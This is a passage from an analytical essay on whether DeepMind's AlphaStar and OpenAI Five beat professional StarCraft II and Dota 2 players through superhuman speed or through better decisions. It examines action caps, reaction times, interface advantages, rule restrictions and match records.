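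In the live game that followed his five losses, MaNa copied AlphaStar's habit of building more workers than usual. He thought it had worked well but was not yet sure that it was right in general.

AlphaStar probably needed both competent strategy and inhuman unit control to win 5–0. Measuring how much worse it would have done without the inhuman control requires games under a tighter speed cap, which DeepMind played later in 2019.

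### Did imitation force DeepMind to loosen the cap?

Aleksi Pietikäinen, whose critical analysis spread widely after the broadcast, tried to explain why the caps were so high. Boing Boing quotes his claims that AlphaStar had played with superhuman speed and precision, and that DeepMind had failed to limit it to what a person could physically do and was most likely aware of this. It also quotes his claim that the cause was most likely AlphaStar's inability to unlearn the human habit of "spam clicking", or issuing needless commands.

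To illustrate the proposed mechanism, suppose DeepMind first caps the agent at 300 APM, which allows 25 actions in a five-second battle. If the agent has learned from people to give every order four times, it can give only six different orders in that time, too few to control an army. Doubling the cap to make room for the repetition raises that to twelve. But if later training removes the repetition, the 600 APM cap lets the agent give 50 different orders in five seconds, enough for superhuman control.

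Vinyals confirmed some of this. He said that AlphaStar did repeat commands needlessly and that the habit came from imitation. He also said that early agents trained with very low APM "did not micro at all". Pietikäinen's account predicts this, but it could also have happened because the agents had too few actions to spare or had not trained for long enough.

DeepMind's statements don't show that spam clicking was the reason for the caps, and the company could have dealt with it in other ways. It could have removed redundant clicks from the human recordings, or deducted a tiny amount from the agent's reward for each click. Vinyals said that DeepMind took its numbers from human play and set them somewhat high, which explains the caps without assuming that the company hid a failure.

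Korzekwa's findings also cast some doubt on the claim that AlphaStar could not unlearn spam clicking, since he found none in its combat bursts. If the habit survived, it did so mostly outside fights, where it made little difference. Any clicks AlphaStar still wasted would have inflated its APM above its real speed, which makes the contest look more even.

Pietikäinen's first claim is much better supported than the third, and the second combines a fair criticism with a guess about motives. The caps allowed bursts that no professional in Korzekwa's sample clearly matched, while DeepMind's chart of average APM suggested otherwise. It is unknown whether anyone at DeepMind meant to mislead readers. The company had published the recordings that let critics check, and it corrected the chart's caption within a week but kept its conclusion about superior decisions. The essay *AI Hasn’t Really Mastered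 StarCraft II* is milder than Pietikäinen's critique. It calls the AI a remarkable achievement and accepts the constraints on the matches, but argues that the developers overstated how human its speed and perception were.

### Why AlphaStar lost the live game

For the first several minutes of the live game, AlphaStar seemed to be doing well. Then MaNa loaded Immortals into a Warp Prism, a flying transport, and began dropping them into AlphaStar's base. Each time, AlphaStar brought its whole army home, then sent it out again when the transport left. It never built a Phoenix, a fighter that could have shot the transport down. The repeated retreats gave MaNa time to build a large force of Immortals, which crushed AlphaStar's Stalkers.

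Korzekwa considers three explanations: the camera, shorter training, and flaws that had been there all along.

The camera showed the new version full detail for only about one screen at a time, so it had to use actions to move its view and remember what was happening elsewhere. Korzekwa noticed that it handled events on opposite sides of the map less well and was less willing to split its army, which is consistent with these limits. In the December games, AlphaStar had used its wider view to fight in several places at once.

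DeepMind, however, argued from its own tests that the whole-map view had not won the December matches. It trained two new agents, one with the camera and one without, and the camera agent ended up almost as strong, with an estimated rating above 7,000. But the rating came from games against other AlphaStar agents, which may never have tried the kind of raid that MaNa used. The test also didn't measure the effect of click speed, since it compared only two ways of seeing the map.

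The camera agent that played the live match had trained for only seven days, about half as long as the agents that beat MaNa in December. Korzekwa thinks this mattered, because the agents that played TLO had a similar amount of training and lost 94% of their games against the ones that later played MaNa. This comparison may exaggerate the handicap, because the TLO agents trained while the league was still developing, whereas the camera agent trained against a league that was already strong. If the camera agent's rating of over 7,000 is right, it was about as good against other agents as MaNa's December opponents.

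The remaining explanation is that AlphaStar had flaws the league had not exposed. An agent learns to counter the tactics its opponents use, so it could play millions of games without learning to counter a raid that no copy ever tried. Korzekwa leans towards the first two explanations but finds this one hard to dismiss, partly because players who met later versions of AlphaStar reported similar lapses, such as placing buildings where they trapped its own units. The game also supports this explanation, because AlphaStar evidently detected the transport and responded every time it arrived, but had no better response than marching its entire army back and forth.

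Silver said it was hard to tell whether the weakness came from the camera, the training time or the different opponents. A single game can't show which of these was responsible, and more than one may have contributed. It would have been useful to have MaNa try the same raid against the December agents, which saw the whole map and had trained for longer. If they had also marched back and forth, the camera and the shorter training would be unlikely causes.

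A human supervisor on the loop would have had time to correct AlphaStar's response to the raid in the live game, since the mistake lasted for minutes and was plain to the people watching. The supervisor could have told it to leave a few units at home, build a Phoenix and send the rest of the army forward, and none of those orders needed to arrive within a second. In the Stalker battle in the fourth game, by contrast, AlphaStar's advantage came from actions too fast for anyone to approve.

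## AlphaStar under tighter limits

In 2019, DeepMind retrained AlphaStar and entered it on StarCraft II's public ranked ladder. This version, which Vinyals and colleagues described in *Nature* that October, had to use a camera interface and obey a stricter action cap. Its results are therefore better evidence of how well AlphaStar made decisions than the December matches are. In a separate experiment, DeepMind raised and lowered the cap, which comes closer than any of the matches to measuring how much speed helped.

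### What the new limits allowed

With the camera interface, AlphaStar still received the location of any enemy outside its view that one of its units could see, but not the enemy's type or remaining health. Some commands, such as placing a building, worked only inside the view.

AlphaStar could take at most 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds, or 264 a minute. According to DeepMind, each action combined a choice of units, a command and a target, which the game's counter could score as up to three actions. A rate of 264 could therefore appear in the game as 792 actions per minute (APM). Camera movements also counted toward the limit, although the game leaves them out of APM. The December version could take up to 50 actions in five seconds, but if DeepMind counted those actions differently, the real reduction was smaller than the drop from 50 to 22.

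AlphaStar takes about 110 milliseconds to act on what it sees, and it looks at the game every 370 milliseconds on average. From these two delays we can roughly estimate its reaction time to a surprise, such as an enemy stepping out of the fog. If the enemy appears at a random moment between two looks 370 milliseconds apart, AlphaStar sees it 185 milliseconds later on average. Acting takes another 110 milliseconds, so the mean reaction time is 295 milliseconds, provided AlphaStar responds at the first look. That is slightly slower than a simple human reaction, which takes roughly 250 milliseconds.

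The true mean wait for random surprises is higher because the gaps between looks vary, sometimes reaching several seconds, and a surprise is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one. If half the gaps lasted 100 milliseconds and half lasted 640, the average gap would still be 370 milliseconds, but the average wait would be about 284 milliseconds instead of 185.

But surprises in StarCraft come mostly in fights rather than at random moments, and AlphaStar could choose to look more often during a fight. Like the December version, it could respond much faster when an enemy appeared just before a look. In this version, that response took about 110 milliseconds.

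The 110-millisecond delay applied only in real matches, so AlphaStar had not trained with it. It still performed well, so a delay of that size cannot have severely weakened its play.

### A league that looks for weaknesses

DeepMind also changed the training league, which matters because AlphaStar's earlier opponents may never have tried a raid like the one MaNa used to win in January. The new league had three kinds of agent. Main agents, one for each race, tried to beat all opponents. Main exploiters played against the current main agents to find their flaws, and league exploiters searched for strategies that no agent in the league could beat.

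Main agents played about a third of their games against each other and most of the rest against frozen copies of past agents. The league picked each copy with a probability proportional to (1 − x)^p, where x is the share of games the main agent wins against that copy, so copies it always beat were never picked. A higher p makes hard opponents more likely. With p = 1, a copy that the main agent beats half the time is picked five times as often as one it beats 90% of the time.

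AlphaStar learned to plug a gap in a defensive wall of buildings with a single unit. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*, Oriol Vinyals credited this especially to the exploiters, which would have slipped through an imperfect wall.

Training lasted 44 days and left almost 900 frozen players in the league.

### Ninety games against strangers

In July 2019, players on the European server were invited to opt in to possible games against AlphaStar, and most accepted. AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts and wasn't given its opponents' identities. The ladder's usual system chose the opponent and one of four maps for each game.

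DeepMind tested three versions. The first had only imitated human games, and its average rating of 3,699 put it above 84% of players. The second, after 27 days in the league, reached the top 0.5%. The final version played 30 games with each race:

| Race | Rating | Wins in 30 games |
|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 25 |
| Terran | 6,048 | 18 |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 18 |

All three ratings were at Grandmaster level and, according to the paper, above those of 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the server. League training raised the average rating by more than 2,300 points over the imitation-only version. AlphaStar may have learned to use more of the actions it was allowed, or to click more precisely, but the cap prevented the bursts of rapid actions that had drawn complaints in January.

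Blizzard's rating model helps put these numbers in context. Vinyals and colleagues give the chance of winning as approximately

P(win) = Φ((own rating − opponent's rating) / 568)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations from its middle. TLO, who had lost 5–0 to the December version, had a ladder rating of 6,336. The model gives AlphaStar's Protoss agent about a 46% chance of beating a player with that rating. Against a player rated 7,000, around the level of the best in the world, the chance falls to 10% for the Protoss agent and 2% for the Zerg agent.

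After thirty games, these ratings are uncertain by about 130 to 150 points in either direction, but even adding that margin would not put AlphaStar among the best players. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* states that AlphaStar could not beat the world's best player, although AIs had done so in chess and Go.

The ladder games also did not show how AlphaStar would fare against someone who had studied it. AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts, so opponents could not prepare, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the games did not directly measure whether people could exploit it by playing it repeatedly. Within the league, the main agents got better at beating test agents that followed 17 set strategies. Those test agents had trained separately, but DeepMind chose the strategies, and a professional looking for a weakness might find a strategy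 that was not among them.

### How fast AlphaStar played

Vinyals and colleagues compared AlphaStar's speed with that of human players in ladder games.

| Race | Player | Average APM | Average EPM | APM exceeded 0.1% of the time | Highest APM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | AlphaStar | 200 | 183 | 554 | 755 |
| Terran | People | 260 | 174 | 789 | 890 |
| Protoss | AlphaStar | 205 | 187 | 537 | 621 |
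| Protoss | People | 234 | 165 | 907 | 1,814 |
| Zerg | AlphaStar | 259 | 211 | 823 | 1,192 |
| Zerg | People | 317 | 205 | 1,663 | 4,199 |

AlphaStar averaged 12% to 23% fewer actions per minute (APM) than people but 3% to 13% more effective actions per minute (EPM), because it wasted fewer actions.

AlphaStar's peaks were much lower than people's, as the paper stresses, but the difference means little. A rate of 4,199 APM is 70 commands a second, which a person can produce only by holding down a key. EPM includes these commands too, so the highest human EPM with Zerg was still 4,166. AlphaStar's Zerg peak of 1,192 exceeds the 792 that its cap seems to allow, probably because the cap didn't count duplicate actions.

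A better comparison would look only at combat. The professionals in Korzekwa's sample usually peaked at no more than 350 APM in combat, so a peak of 537 could still be fast for a battle. But the game's counter recorded some of AlphaStar's single actions as two or three, so the figures are hard to compare directly.

### Raising and lowering the cap

To find out how much the cap mattered, DeepMind trained separate agents under different caps and rated each one over 11,000 games against a fixed set of other AlphaStar agents. The ratings use an Elo scale, on which a larger gap between two players means the stronger one wins more often. An agent that never acts scores 0, and the game's built-in "Elite" opponent scores 603.

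| Cap, relative to AlphaStar's | Most actions in five seconds | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 2 | 1,145 |
| 25% | about 5 | 1,419 |
| 50% | 11 | 1,536 |
| 100% | 22 | 1,540 |
| 200% | 44 | 1,411 |
| No cap | unlimited | 1,392 |

Vinyals and colleagues say that reducing APM substantially reduces performance in the lower half of the range, but the large drop came at a tenth of the cap, where the agent could act only about once every two seconds. The agent lost only 4 points when the cap was halved, which could be chance. At a quarter of the cap it lost 121 points, enough for the agent with the full cap to beat it in about six games in ten.

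More surprisingly, doubling the cap lowered performance by 129 points, and removing it lowered performance by 148. An agent with a higher cap could leave the extra actions unused and play as before, so the loss must come from what it learned. The paper's tentative explanation is that a faster agent spends more of its training refining micro and less exploring different strategies.

TLO saw something similar while advising the project. He told Rock Paper Shotgun that before the tighter APM limits, AlphaStar's play was "a little bit degenerate", often relying on one kind of unit and one perfectly executed attack. He said its strategies became more varied soon after the limits came in.

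Other tests in the same paper also suggest that variety helped. AlphaStar lost 140 points when its training wasn't guided by information about human build orders, about as much as when the cap was removed. It gained 284 points when both kinds of exploiter were added to the league. These results don't prove that the uncapped agent fell behind for lack of variety, since DeepMind didn't report how varied its strategies were.

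The experiment was also narrow, using one map and only Protoss against Protoss, with no exploiters in the league. Each agent trained for 10 billion steps, or about two and a third days at the speed the paper gives, compared with 44 days for the ladder version. With longer training, an uncapped agent might overtake the others after it has finished refining its micro.

The opponents were also all AlphaStar agents, and rapid, precise micro may be worth more against people, who can't match it. The December agents had looser limits and won all ten of their games against professionals, so the ratings don't show that extra speed would have been useless on the ladder.

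The experiment shows that AlphaStar's method could produce an agent almost as strong with half the actions. This makes it less likely that the ladder results depended on acting at the full rate the cap allowed.

The quarter cap allows about as many actions as a human supervisor who spends one second approving each. An agent trained under this cap would still win about four games in ten against one with the full cap. Limiting the number of actions may therefore weaken an AI much less than one would expect, if it has learned to save its actions for what matters. But a supervisor would also delay each action by a second, which DeepMind did not test. An agent trained at full speed also might not adapt if someone suddenly cut its actions to a quarter.

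### What the camera cost

An agent that had only imitated human games beat the built-in Elite opponent in 87% of games with the camera interface, while a similar agent without the interface won 96%. The camera therefore roughly tripled the share of games the agent failed to win, from 4% to 13%.

Access to the whole map clearly helps, but this test can't show how much it would have helped the final AlphaStar against a Grandmaster, because the Elite opponent is weak and an imitation-only agent may manage its camera poorly. In an earlier test that DeepMind described in January, the camera made little difference to fully trained agents.

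### Advantages the limits left in place

TLO judged the new version favourably. In a statement printed in the *Nature* paper, he wrote that AlphaStar's control was excellent and precise but "doesn't feel superhuman", and that AlphaStar was better than people in some ways and worse in others. When he attacked in several places at once, it sometimes missed something. He had also seen it destroy its own units with an area attack.

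TLO knew AlphaStar well and could judge its control better than most people, but he was not independent. He advised DeepMind on making the match conditions fair, co-authored the paper, and is the professional player it cites as having approved those conditions. Two other professionals who had advised the team also praised AlphaStar in DeepMind's announcement, though one of them, MaNa, added that he could still spot some of its weaknesses.

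Some ladder players were less convinced that AlphaStar's control was human. Fifty games into the second version's test, players noticed that three accounts had played the same number of games over a similar period. Scientific American reports that people who watched the recordings saw actions that would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, for a person. DeepMind then began switching accounts to keep AlphaStar hidden.

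The paper itself lists several ways in which AlphaStar's interface was better than a screen and mouse:

- AlphaStar could select any set of its units anywhere on the map, while a person has to prepare groups in advance or move the view.
- It could aim more accurately than a person at places outside its camera view, although it aimed less accurately inside the view.
- It received some information directly that people must infer or remember, such as an enemy's armour upgrades, the time until a unit could fire again, and units hidden behind others.

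Vinyals and colleagues thought that AlphaStar didn't exploit its extra abilities to select and aim, because imitation had given it human habits. Vinyals told Rock Paper Shotgun that AlphaStar could click to within about half the width of a medium-sized unit. TLO thought that reading exact numbers might help AlphaStar notice that it had 32 units against 31, but considered such cases marginal.

AlphaStar also had the advantage of being able to select a squad and order it to attack in one action, whereas a person needs two. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) call this a superhuman capability in *TStarBot-X*, and their own StarCraft agent shared it. About 80% to 85% of that agent's actions counted as effective, compared with about 50% for an earlier version that had to select first and then give the order. On the ladder, AlphaStar's EPM was 81% to 92% of its APM, while people's was 65% to 71%.

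AlphaStar thus had no large advantage in the average number of useful actions, but it had a modest advantage in how much each action could do, which neither the action cap nor the camera removed.

Dave Churchill, an AI researcher at Memorial University of Newfoundland who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, was more concerned with AlphaStar's strategy. He called it the strongest AI for any StarCraft game so far, but thought it was still vulnerable to strategies it hadn't seen and "not yet even close" to a world champion's level. AlphaStar's ratings support his view that it was well short of a world champion. DeepMind didn't run the test needed to check its vulnerability to new strategies, in which strong players would know they were facing AlphaStar and could study its games.

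### Later StarCraft agents

Han and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Tencent came close to repeating the experiment with far less computing power. They trained TStarBot-X with methods based on AlphaStar's, but only to play Zerg against Zerg on one map.

At that scale, a close copy of AlphaStar's league kept settling on one of two early attacks. The researchers therefore started some exploiters from agents that specialised in particular units or strategies, and wrote rules that guided training in a few situations, such as when an agent saw flying enemies and had to choose which building to make. These changes made the agents' play more varied and the main agent stronger.

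TStarBot-X averaged 232 APM and peaked at 609, both below AlphaStar's figures with Zerg. It also faced a delay of 134 to 179 milliseconds on top of the waits it chose. It beat two players from the Master league, one level below Grandmaster, by 11–0 and 13–0. Against two Grandmasters it won 7–0 and 4–1.

These results support the view that an agent can beat strong players without a very high action rate. They are less persuasive about decisions in general, because TStarBot-X had no camera limit and could attend to the whole map at once. The two Master players also specialised in other races and had to play Zerg. The Grandmaster who won a game said that the agent multitasked poorly and struggled against an opponent who multitasked. This is surprising given its view of the map, and it suggests that an AI needs more than a wide view and fast actions to divide its attention well.

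Han and colleagues also mention a Terran agent, trained by similar methods, that won some exhibition matches against professionals, although they found many details of its experiments unclear. Huang and colleagues (2023), in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, describe their agent as "better and superhuman" and report that it needed orders of magnitude less computing power than AlphaStar. Training with less computing power makes tests like DeepMind's easier to run, but an agent's strength alone doesn't show how much of it comes from speed.

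*A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) and the textbook-style survey *Learning to Play* (2026) still build their accounts of StarCraft II around AlphaStar.

Some newer research simplifies the game for the agent instead of imposing human limits. *Two-Bridge* (2026), a set of StarCraft II test scenarios, locks the camera onto the agent's own units so that the agent doesn't also have to learn where to look. This makes training easier but removes the competition for attention that DeepMind wanted the camera to create.

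Agents trained by reinforcement learning can also play very differently from humans when nothing pushes them towards human habits. In *AVA* (2025), a small panel that included one professional rated StarCraft II agents without knowing which type they were watching. The expert raters gave the reinforcement-learning agents average scores of 1.3 to 2.0 out of 5 and criticised them for exploiting quirks of the game. Language models have also begun to play StarCraft. In *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025) they played each other and the built-in opponent, and in *JEV-Star* (2026) they played on small combat maps. Swerdlow, in *Brood War Bench*, found none that played the original game beyond a beginner's level.

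*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent for a simpler strategy game. The agent had a longer public test than AlphaStar, leading a public ladder's weekly standings ten weeks in a row. In that time the ladder recorded 173,776 ranked games among 14,616 players, and the agent came first under every rating method the researchers tried. Regular players had weeks to find a weakness in it, whereas AlphaStar's final version played 90 games from changing accounts.

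## OpenAI Five: reaction time, teamwork and simplified rules

DeepMind tested how a tighter cap on actions affected AlphaStar, but OpenAI published no comparable test of reaction time, the kind of speed that matters most in Dota 2. The evidence on whether speed won OpenAI Five's matches is therefore indirect, and much of it comes from the match record. The system's reaction time stayed roughly the same throughout, but it won only one of its five major games against top professionals in August 2018 and then all twelve from October onwards.

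### Five copies of one network

OpenAI Five's identical networks have about 159 million parameters each and keep separate memories. One input identifies the hero each copy controls. Each copy receives about 16,000 numbers describing the game, rather than the picture on the screen, through the programming interface that Dota 2's maker, Valve, provides for bots. Berner and colleagues chose this input because they wanted to study strategy rather than vision, and because drawing every frame would have required far more computing power.

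Dota 2 runs at 30 frames a second, and the network acts on every fourth frame, so each hero can take at most 450 actions a minute. OpenAI (2018) reported an actual average of 150 to 170 when it announced the system in June 2018. Five heroes at that rate produce about 800 actions a minute, so a supervisor who spent one second on each could approve only about one in 13.

The network started by playing randomly. In training, it played against its latest version in 80% of games and an older version in the rest. It earned rewards for winning and for things that good players value, such as gaining gold and destroying buildings. As training went on, OpenAI carried over what the network had learned to larger networks and newer versions of the game.

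### From 80 to 217 milliseconds

In June 2018, OpenAI Five's reaction time averaged about 82 milliseconds, or 2.5 frames of about 33 milliseconds each. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman explained the figure in The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2*. An event could happen zero to three frames before the network next received data, for an average wait of 1.5 frames, and the network could respond one frame later.

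The final version took longer to react because the game kept running while the network computed its response. The network received new information one to four frames after an event, and its action followed four frames later.

| Version | Wait for data | Time to act | Total | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | 0–3 frames | 1 frame | 33–133 ms | 2.5 frames, about 80 ms |
| Final | 1–4 frames | 4 frames | 167–267 ms | 6.5 frames, 217 ms |

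Fairness was one reason for the change. Another, according to Berner and colleagues, was that running the game and the network at the same time made better use of OpenAI's computers.

In July 2018, OpenAI announced that it had raised OpenAI Five's reaction time from 80 to 200 milliseconds. It said it had seen no evidence that this changed the system's play, and it attributed the system's strength more to teamwork and coordination than to reflexes.

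That is much weaker evidence than a controlled test. OpenAI had also added new heroes and several missing parts of the game since June, so comparing the system before and after would not isolate the effect of the delay. The announcement gave no win rates for a fast and a slow version. Slower reactions could also lose some close fights without noticeably changing the system's style of play.

A better test would be to continue training copies of one trained network with different delays, then have the copies play each other and people. Berner and colleagues ran experiments of this kind on other settings, but not on reaction time. Including a delay of a second or more would also show how much waiting for a person might weaken play, which a change from 80 to 200 milliseconds is too small to show.

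### The match record

Berner and colleagues list these major matches from August 2018 onwards:

| Date | Opponent | OpenAI Five's result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Exhibition team, mostly former professionals | Won 2, lost 1 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | Won 1, lost 2 |
| 22 August 2018 | paiN Gaming | Lost 1 |
| 23 August 2018 | Chinese all-star team | Lost 1 |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | Won 3 |
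| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | Won 4 |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | Won 3 |
| 13 April 2019 | OG | Won 2 |

In the best-of-three exhibition on 5 August, OpenAI Five faced opponents ranked above 99.95% of Dota players. It won the first two games in about 22 and 25 minutes, roughly half the length of an even game. It lost the third, for which the audience deliberately gave it a bad combination of heroes. According to OpenAI's account (2018), the network's own estimate of its chance of winning was 95% at the start of the first game and 2.9% at the start of the third. Its reaction time was the same in the first and third games, so a poor choice of heroes was enough to outweigh any advantage from its speed.

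Later that month, OpenAI Five played two games at The International, Dota 2's annual world championship, and lost both. PaiN Gaming, one of the world's top 18 teams, beat it in about 52 minutes, and a team of Chinese stars beat it in about 46. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) says the system had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games.

Against paiN, OpenAI Five killed more heroes but gradually lost its defensive towers, according to The Register's *OpenAI bots smashed in their first clash against human Dota 2 pros*. Its heroes also lingered outside the lair of Roshan, a powerful monster, while the human team was free to attack elsewhere. PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International* explains that kills can mislead because repeatedly killing a weak supporting hero earns less gold than killing an important one, and heroes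 use gold to become stronger. OpenAI Five fought well enough to stay close to these teams but made poor use of those fights.

In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, in games of 38 and 21 minutes. Irpan, a machine-learning researcher, pointed out that OG had slipped to about 11th in one ranking by then, but OpenAI Five had already beaten three other professional teams in private. OG's captain, Johan "N0tail" Sundstein, was sure his team could win at least one of five more games, and believed that over 50 games OG would start winning very reliably.

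The 99.4% win rate in the public games that followed comes from 7,215 wins in 7,257 games over four days, but opponents had abandoned 3,140 of the games counted as wins. Without those games, the win rate is

(7,215 − 3,140) / (7,257 − 3,140) = 4,075 / 4,117 = 99.0%

The correction is small and may be too harsh, since people usually abandoned games they were losing. A bigger limitation is that the 3,193 teams played an average of only 2.3 games each, so most had little time to find a weakness.

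Some teams may have found a winning strategy anyway. Only 29 teams won any games, but one won 10, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019), and three others won three in a row. The blog post *Thoughts on Esport AIs* (2018) had predicted that someone would find a strange strategy that beat the system once it was public. Amateurs had already beaten OpenAI's earlier one-on-one bot this way, using unusual items and luring creeps out of position. N0tail's prediction remains untested because OpenAI retired the system from competition after the public games.

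### Reactions, information, aim and coordination

OpenAI Five reacts in 217 milliseconds on average, only slightly faster than a simple human reaction. But the network takes as long to step away from a falling rock as to choose the best target for its most powerful spell. The Register notes that a person will often think for a second or two before casting a critical spell. The network's speed advantage is therefore greatest when a decision is both urgent and difficult, which is also when a human supervisor would need the most time.

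A longer reaction time also does not slow responses to events that the network can predict. In PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros*, MoonMeander, one of the exhibition players, recalled being about to kill an enemy hero when a courier, a unit that carries items, arrived with a healing salve. The hero used it instantly. "No way a human could have done that," MoonMeander said, although a teammate still killed the hero soon afterwards.

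The network could have prepared for the courier's arrival, so the healing could still have arrived on time despite a 200-millisecond delay. Hand-written rules controlled OpenAI Five's couriers, so part of the feat came from those rules. The network's own timing was also less exact than the story suggests, because in practice it acted at intervals of 133 milliseconds. It could choose the precise frame for an action, but Berner and colleagues found that it never learned to do so.

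At each step, OpenAI Five also receives all its available information at once, including the position, health and items of every visible hero. A person has to move the view to watch another part of the map and click on a hero to check its items. Fogged, another exhibition player, said human teams often hesitate while they work out whether they are stronger than the enemy, but OpenAI Five would "just instantly know" and attack. Some of that speed comes from good judgement, but having all the numbers in view also makes it easier to judge a fight quickly.

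Berner and colleagues don't believe that this difference meaningfully weakens the comparison with people, but they didn't test this by restricting what the network could see. In their list of changes, they also report removing some "cheating" observations on 18 August 2018, but they don't explain what these were. The system may therefore have had information during the exhibition that people lacked, though not at The International or against OG.

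To attack an enemy, OpenAI Five picked it from a list of up to 189 units, so it could not misclick in a crowd. It could also calculate the exact range of its attacks. When it aimed at a spot on the ground, however, it had to choose from a grid of 81 points around a unit, which is less precise than a professional with a mouse.

The fourth advantage was coordination. Human teammates talk to each other, and each has to guess what the others will do. OpenAI Five's copies trained together and saw almost the same information. Irpan (2018) pointed out that they hardly needed to communicate, because each could work out what the others had just done from changes in the game. For example, if a teammate's magical energy dropped and one of its spells became unavailable, the other copies could tell that it had just cast that spell.

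The original design had no communication channel between the copies, but the final one had a small link that combined part of the processed information from all five before each copy chose an action. That information included each hero's previous action, so the copies may not have had to infer everything from the game.

OpenAI also trained the heroes to put the team first, using a setting it called team spirit. If a hero earned a reward ρ and the team's average was ρ̄, the hero received

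r = (1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄

where τ is the team spirit. Suppose one hero earns 10 points and its four teammates earn nothing, for an average of 2. With τ at 0, the successful hero keeps all 10 points. With τ at 1, every hero receives 2, so none gains by taking gold that a teammate could use better. OpenAI started with a low value, which helped the heroes learn basic skills, and raised it to 1 during training.

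The commentator and former professional Blitz said the result felt like playing "five selfless players that know a good general strategy". A human team could copy that selflessness, which is a matter of judgement, but would find it harder to strike together within a fraction of a second. That timing would also be hard to preserve if five people each had to approve one hero's actions, because their approvals would arrive at different times. If one person approved the attack as a whole, the five copies could still strike together.

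### Whom the restrictions favoured

OpenAI Five never played the full game. Its final version supported 17 of Dota 2's 117 heroes. This clearly favoured the machine, which had trained on those heroes for the equivalent of thousands of years, while the professionals could not use most of what they knew about the other 100. *The Wire* quotes a player who said at the time of the exhibition that it was as if the two sides had trained for different games and then met in the one the bots knew better.

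The small pool also helped OpenAI Five choose its heroes. With 17 heroes, there are 4,900,896 ways to form two teams of five, few enough for OpenAI to calculate the network's estimated chance of winning for each. A program then made the choice that left the opponents with the least damaging replies. In the first game against OG, the network's estimated chance of winning rose from 52.8% to 65.1% after OG's first choice. WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity* reports that OG had built its team to exploit weaknesses it saw in the bots, so the players evidently judged the match-up differently.

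It is unclear how hard it would have been to add more heroes. In a small experiment, training with 80 heroes was only about 20% slower than with 17, but the experiment covered only the early stages of training. When OpenAI tried to expand the full system to 25 heroes, its play with the new ones reached about the 95th percentile of players after several weeks and was not improving fast enough to reach professional level before the OG match, according to OpenAI (2019).

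OpenAI also banned items that let a player control several units at once, including some that create illusory copies of a hero. Merlini, another exhibition player, thought the ban helped the bots, because they never had to work out which of several identical heroes was real. The players later learned that OpenAI had worried about the opposite problem, that the AI would control many units at once with a perfection no person could match. Berner and colleagues give another reason, that they wanted to avoid the extra technical work. The ban removed the part of Dota 2 most like StarCraft, where AlphaStar's unit control caused so much dispute.

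Couriers made a bigger difference to the style of play. At the exhibition, each hero had its own courier that enemies could not kill, instead of one vulnerable courier for the whole team. These couriers delivered a steady supply of healing items, so OpenAI Five's heroes could keep attacking when they would normally have had to return to base to recover. OpenAI says the system developed its high-pressure style because of this rule. The human players had the same couriers but, unlike OpenAI Five, had not spent months learning to exploit them.

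OpenAI switched to a single courier less than a week before The International. The late change may have hurt the system's play, although OpenAI did not believe it caused the losses. OpenAI Five had also lost two of three games to Team Secret under the old courier rule. By the time it played OG, it had trained with a single courier for almost eight months, so its win over OG did not depend on extra couriers.

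Hand-written rules also decided which items each hero bought and which abilities it improved. The rules probably helped early in training, because the network did not have to discover a sensible plan for itself. Against professionals they were more likely a handicap, because people could change their purchases to counter the enemy while OpenAI Five followed a fixed list. Berner and colleagues believe the system could have become stronger by making these choices itself.

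### Evidence of better decisions

The June 2018 version offers an early reason to doubt that timing was OpenAI Five's main strength. A player earns gold from a creep by landing the killing blow, which takes careful timing. Blitz judged the system only about average at this, even though it reacted in 80 milliseconds. It still won two of its first three games against a semi-professional team in the 99th percentile, under heavily restricted rules.

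OpenAI Five also gave up the side of the map safest for its own heroes to take the enemy's safe side. Professionals had adopted this strategy only in the previous few years, and Blitz said he had learned it after eight years of play. OpenAI Five learned it without training on human games. The exchange unfolds over minutes, so waiting for a person to approve it would not have hurt the team.

Berner and colleagues tested long-term planning more directly by changing how much the network cared about later rewards. They describe this with a horizon,

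H = T / (1 − γ)

where T is the 0.133 seconds between actions and γ is the factor by which a reward loses value with each step of delay. A reward t minutes away counts for about e^(−t/H) of its full value, with H in minutes. If the horizon is 3 minutes, a reward 6 minutes away counts for about 14% of its value. If the horizon is 12 minutes, it counts for about 61%.

The researchers took a skilled agent trained with a 3-minute horizon and continued training copies of it with different horizons. Copies with longer horizons won more often against the original agent, up to the longest horizons tested, 6 to 12 minutes, although the gains shrank. One copy kept the 3-minute horizon and only the horizon differed between copies, so neither extra training alone nor faster reactions explain the difference. This is the best evidence that OpenAI Five's strength came partly from decisions whose benefits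 came minutes later.

The aggressive group play that impressed professionals is harder to interpret. Merlini was surprised by how early and often the bots chased heroes into dangerous territory. Berner and colleagues describe the final system as very good at judging when a badly wounded hero should attack. It also used powerful abilities readily, while people tend to save them for a better moment. These may be better decisions, but some are good only for a player that can calculate damage exactly and coordinate five heroes at once, so a human team that copied the style might lose its heroes.

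The network can also follow a good long-term plan without making one up during a game. *Thoughts on Esport AIs* distinguishes between plans and planning: the network carries out plans that the training process found. This would explain how the system could play a sophisticated strategy and still be helpless when teams at The International trapped its heroes in situations it hadn't learned to escape.

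### Why the results changed

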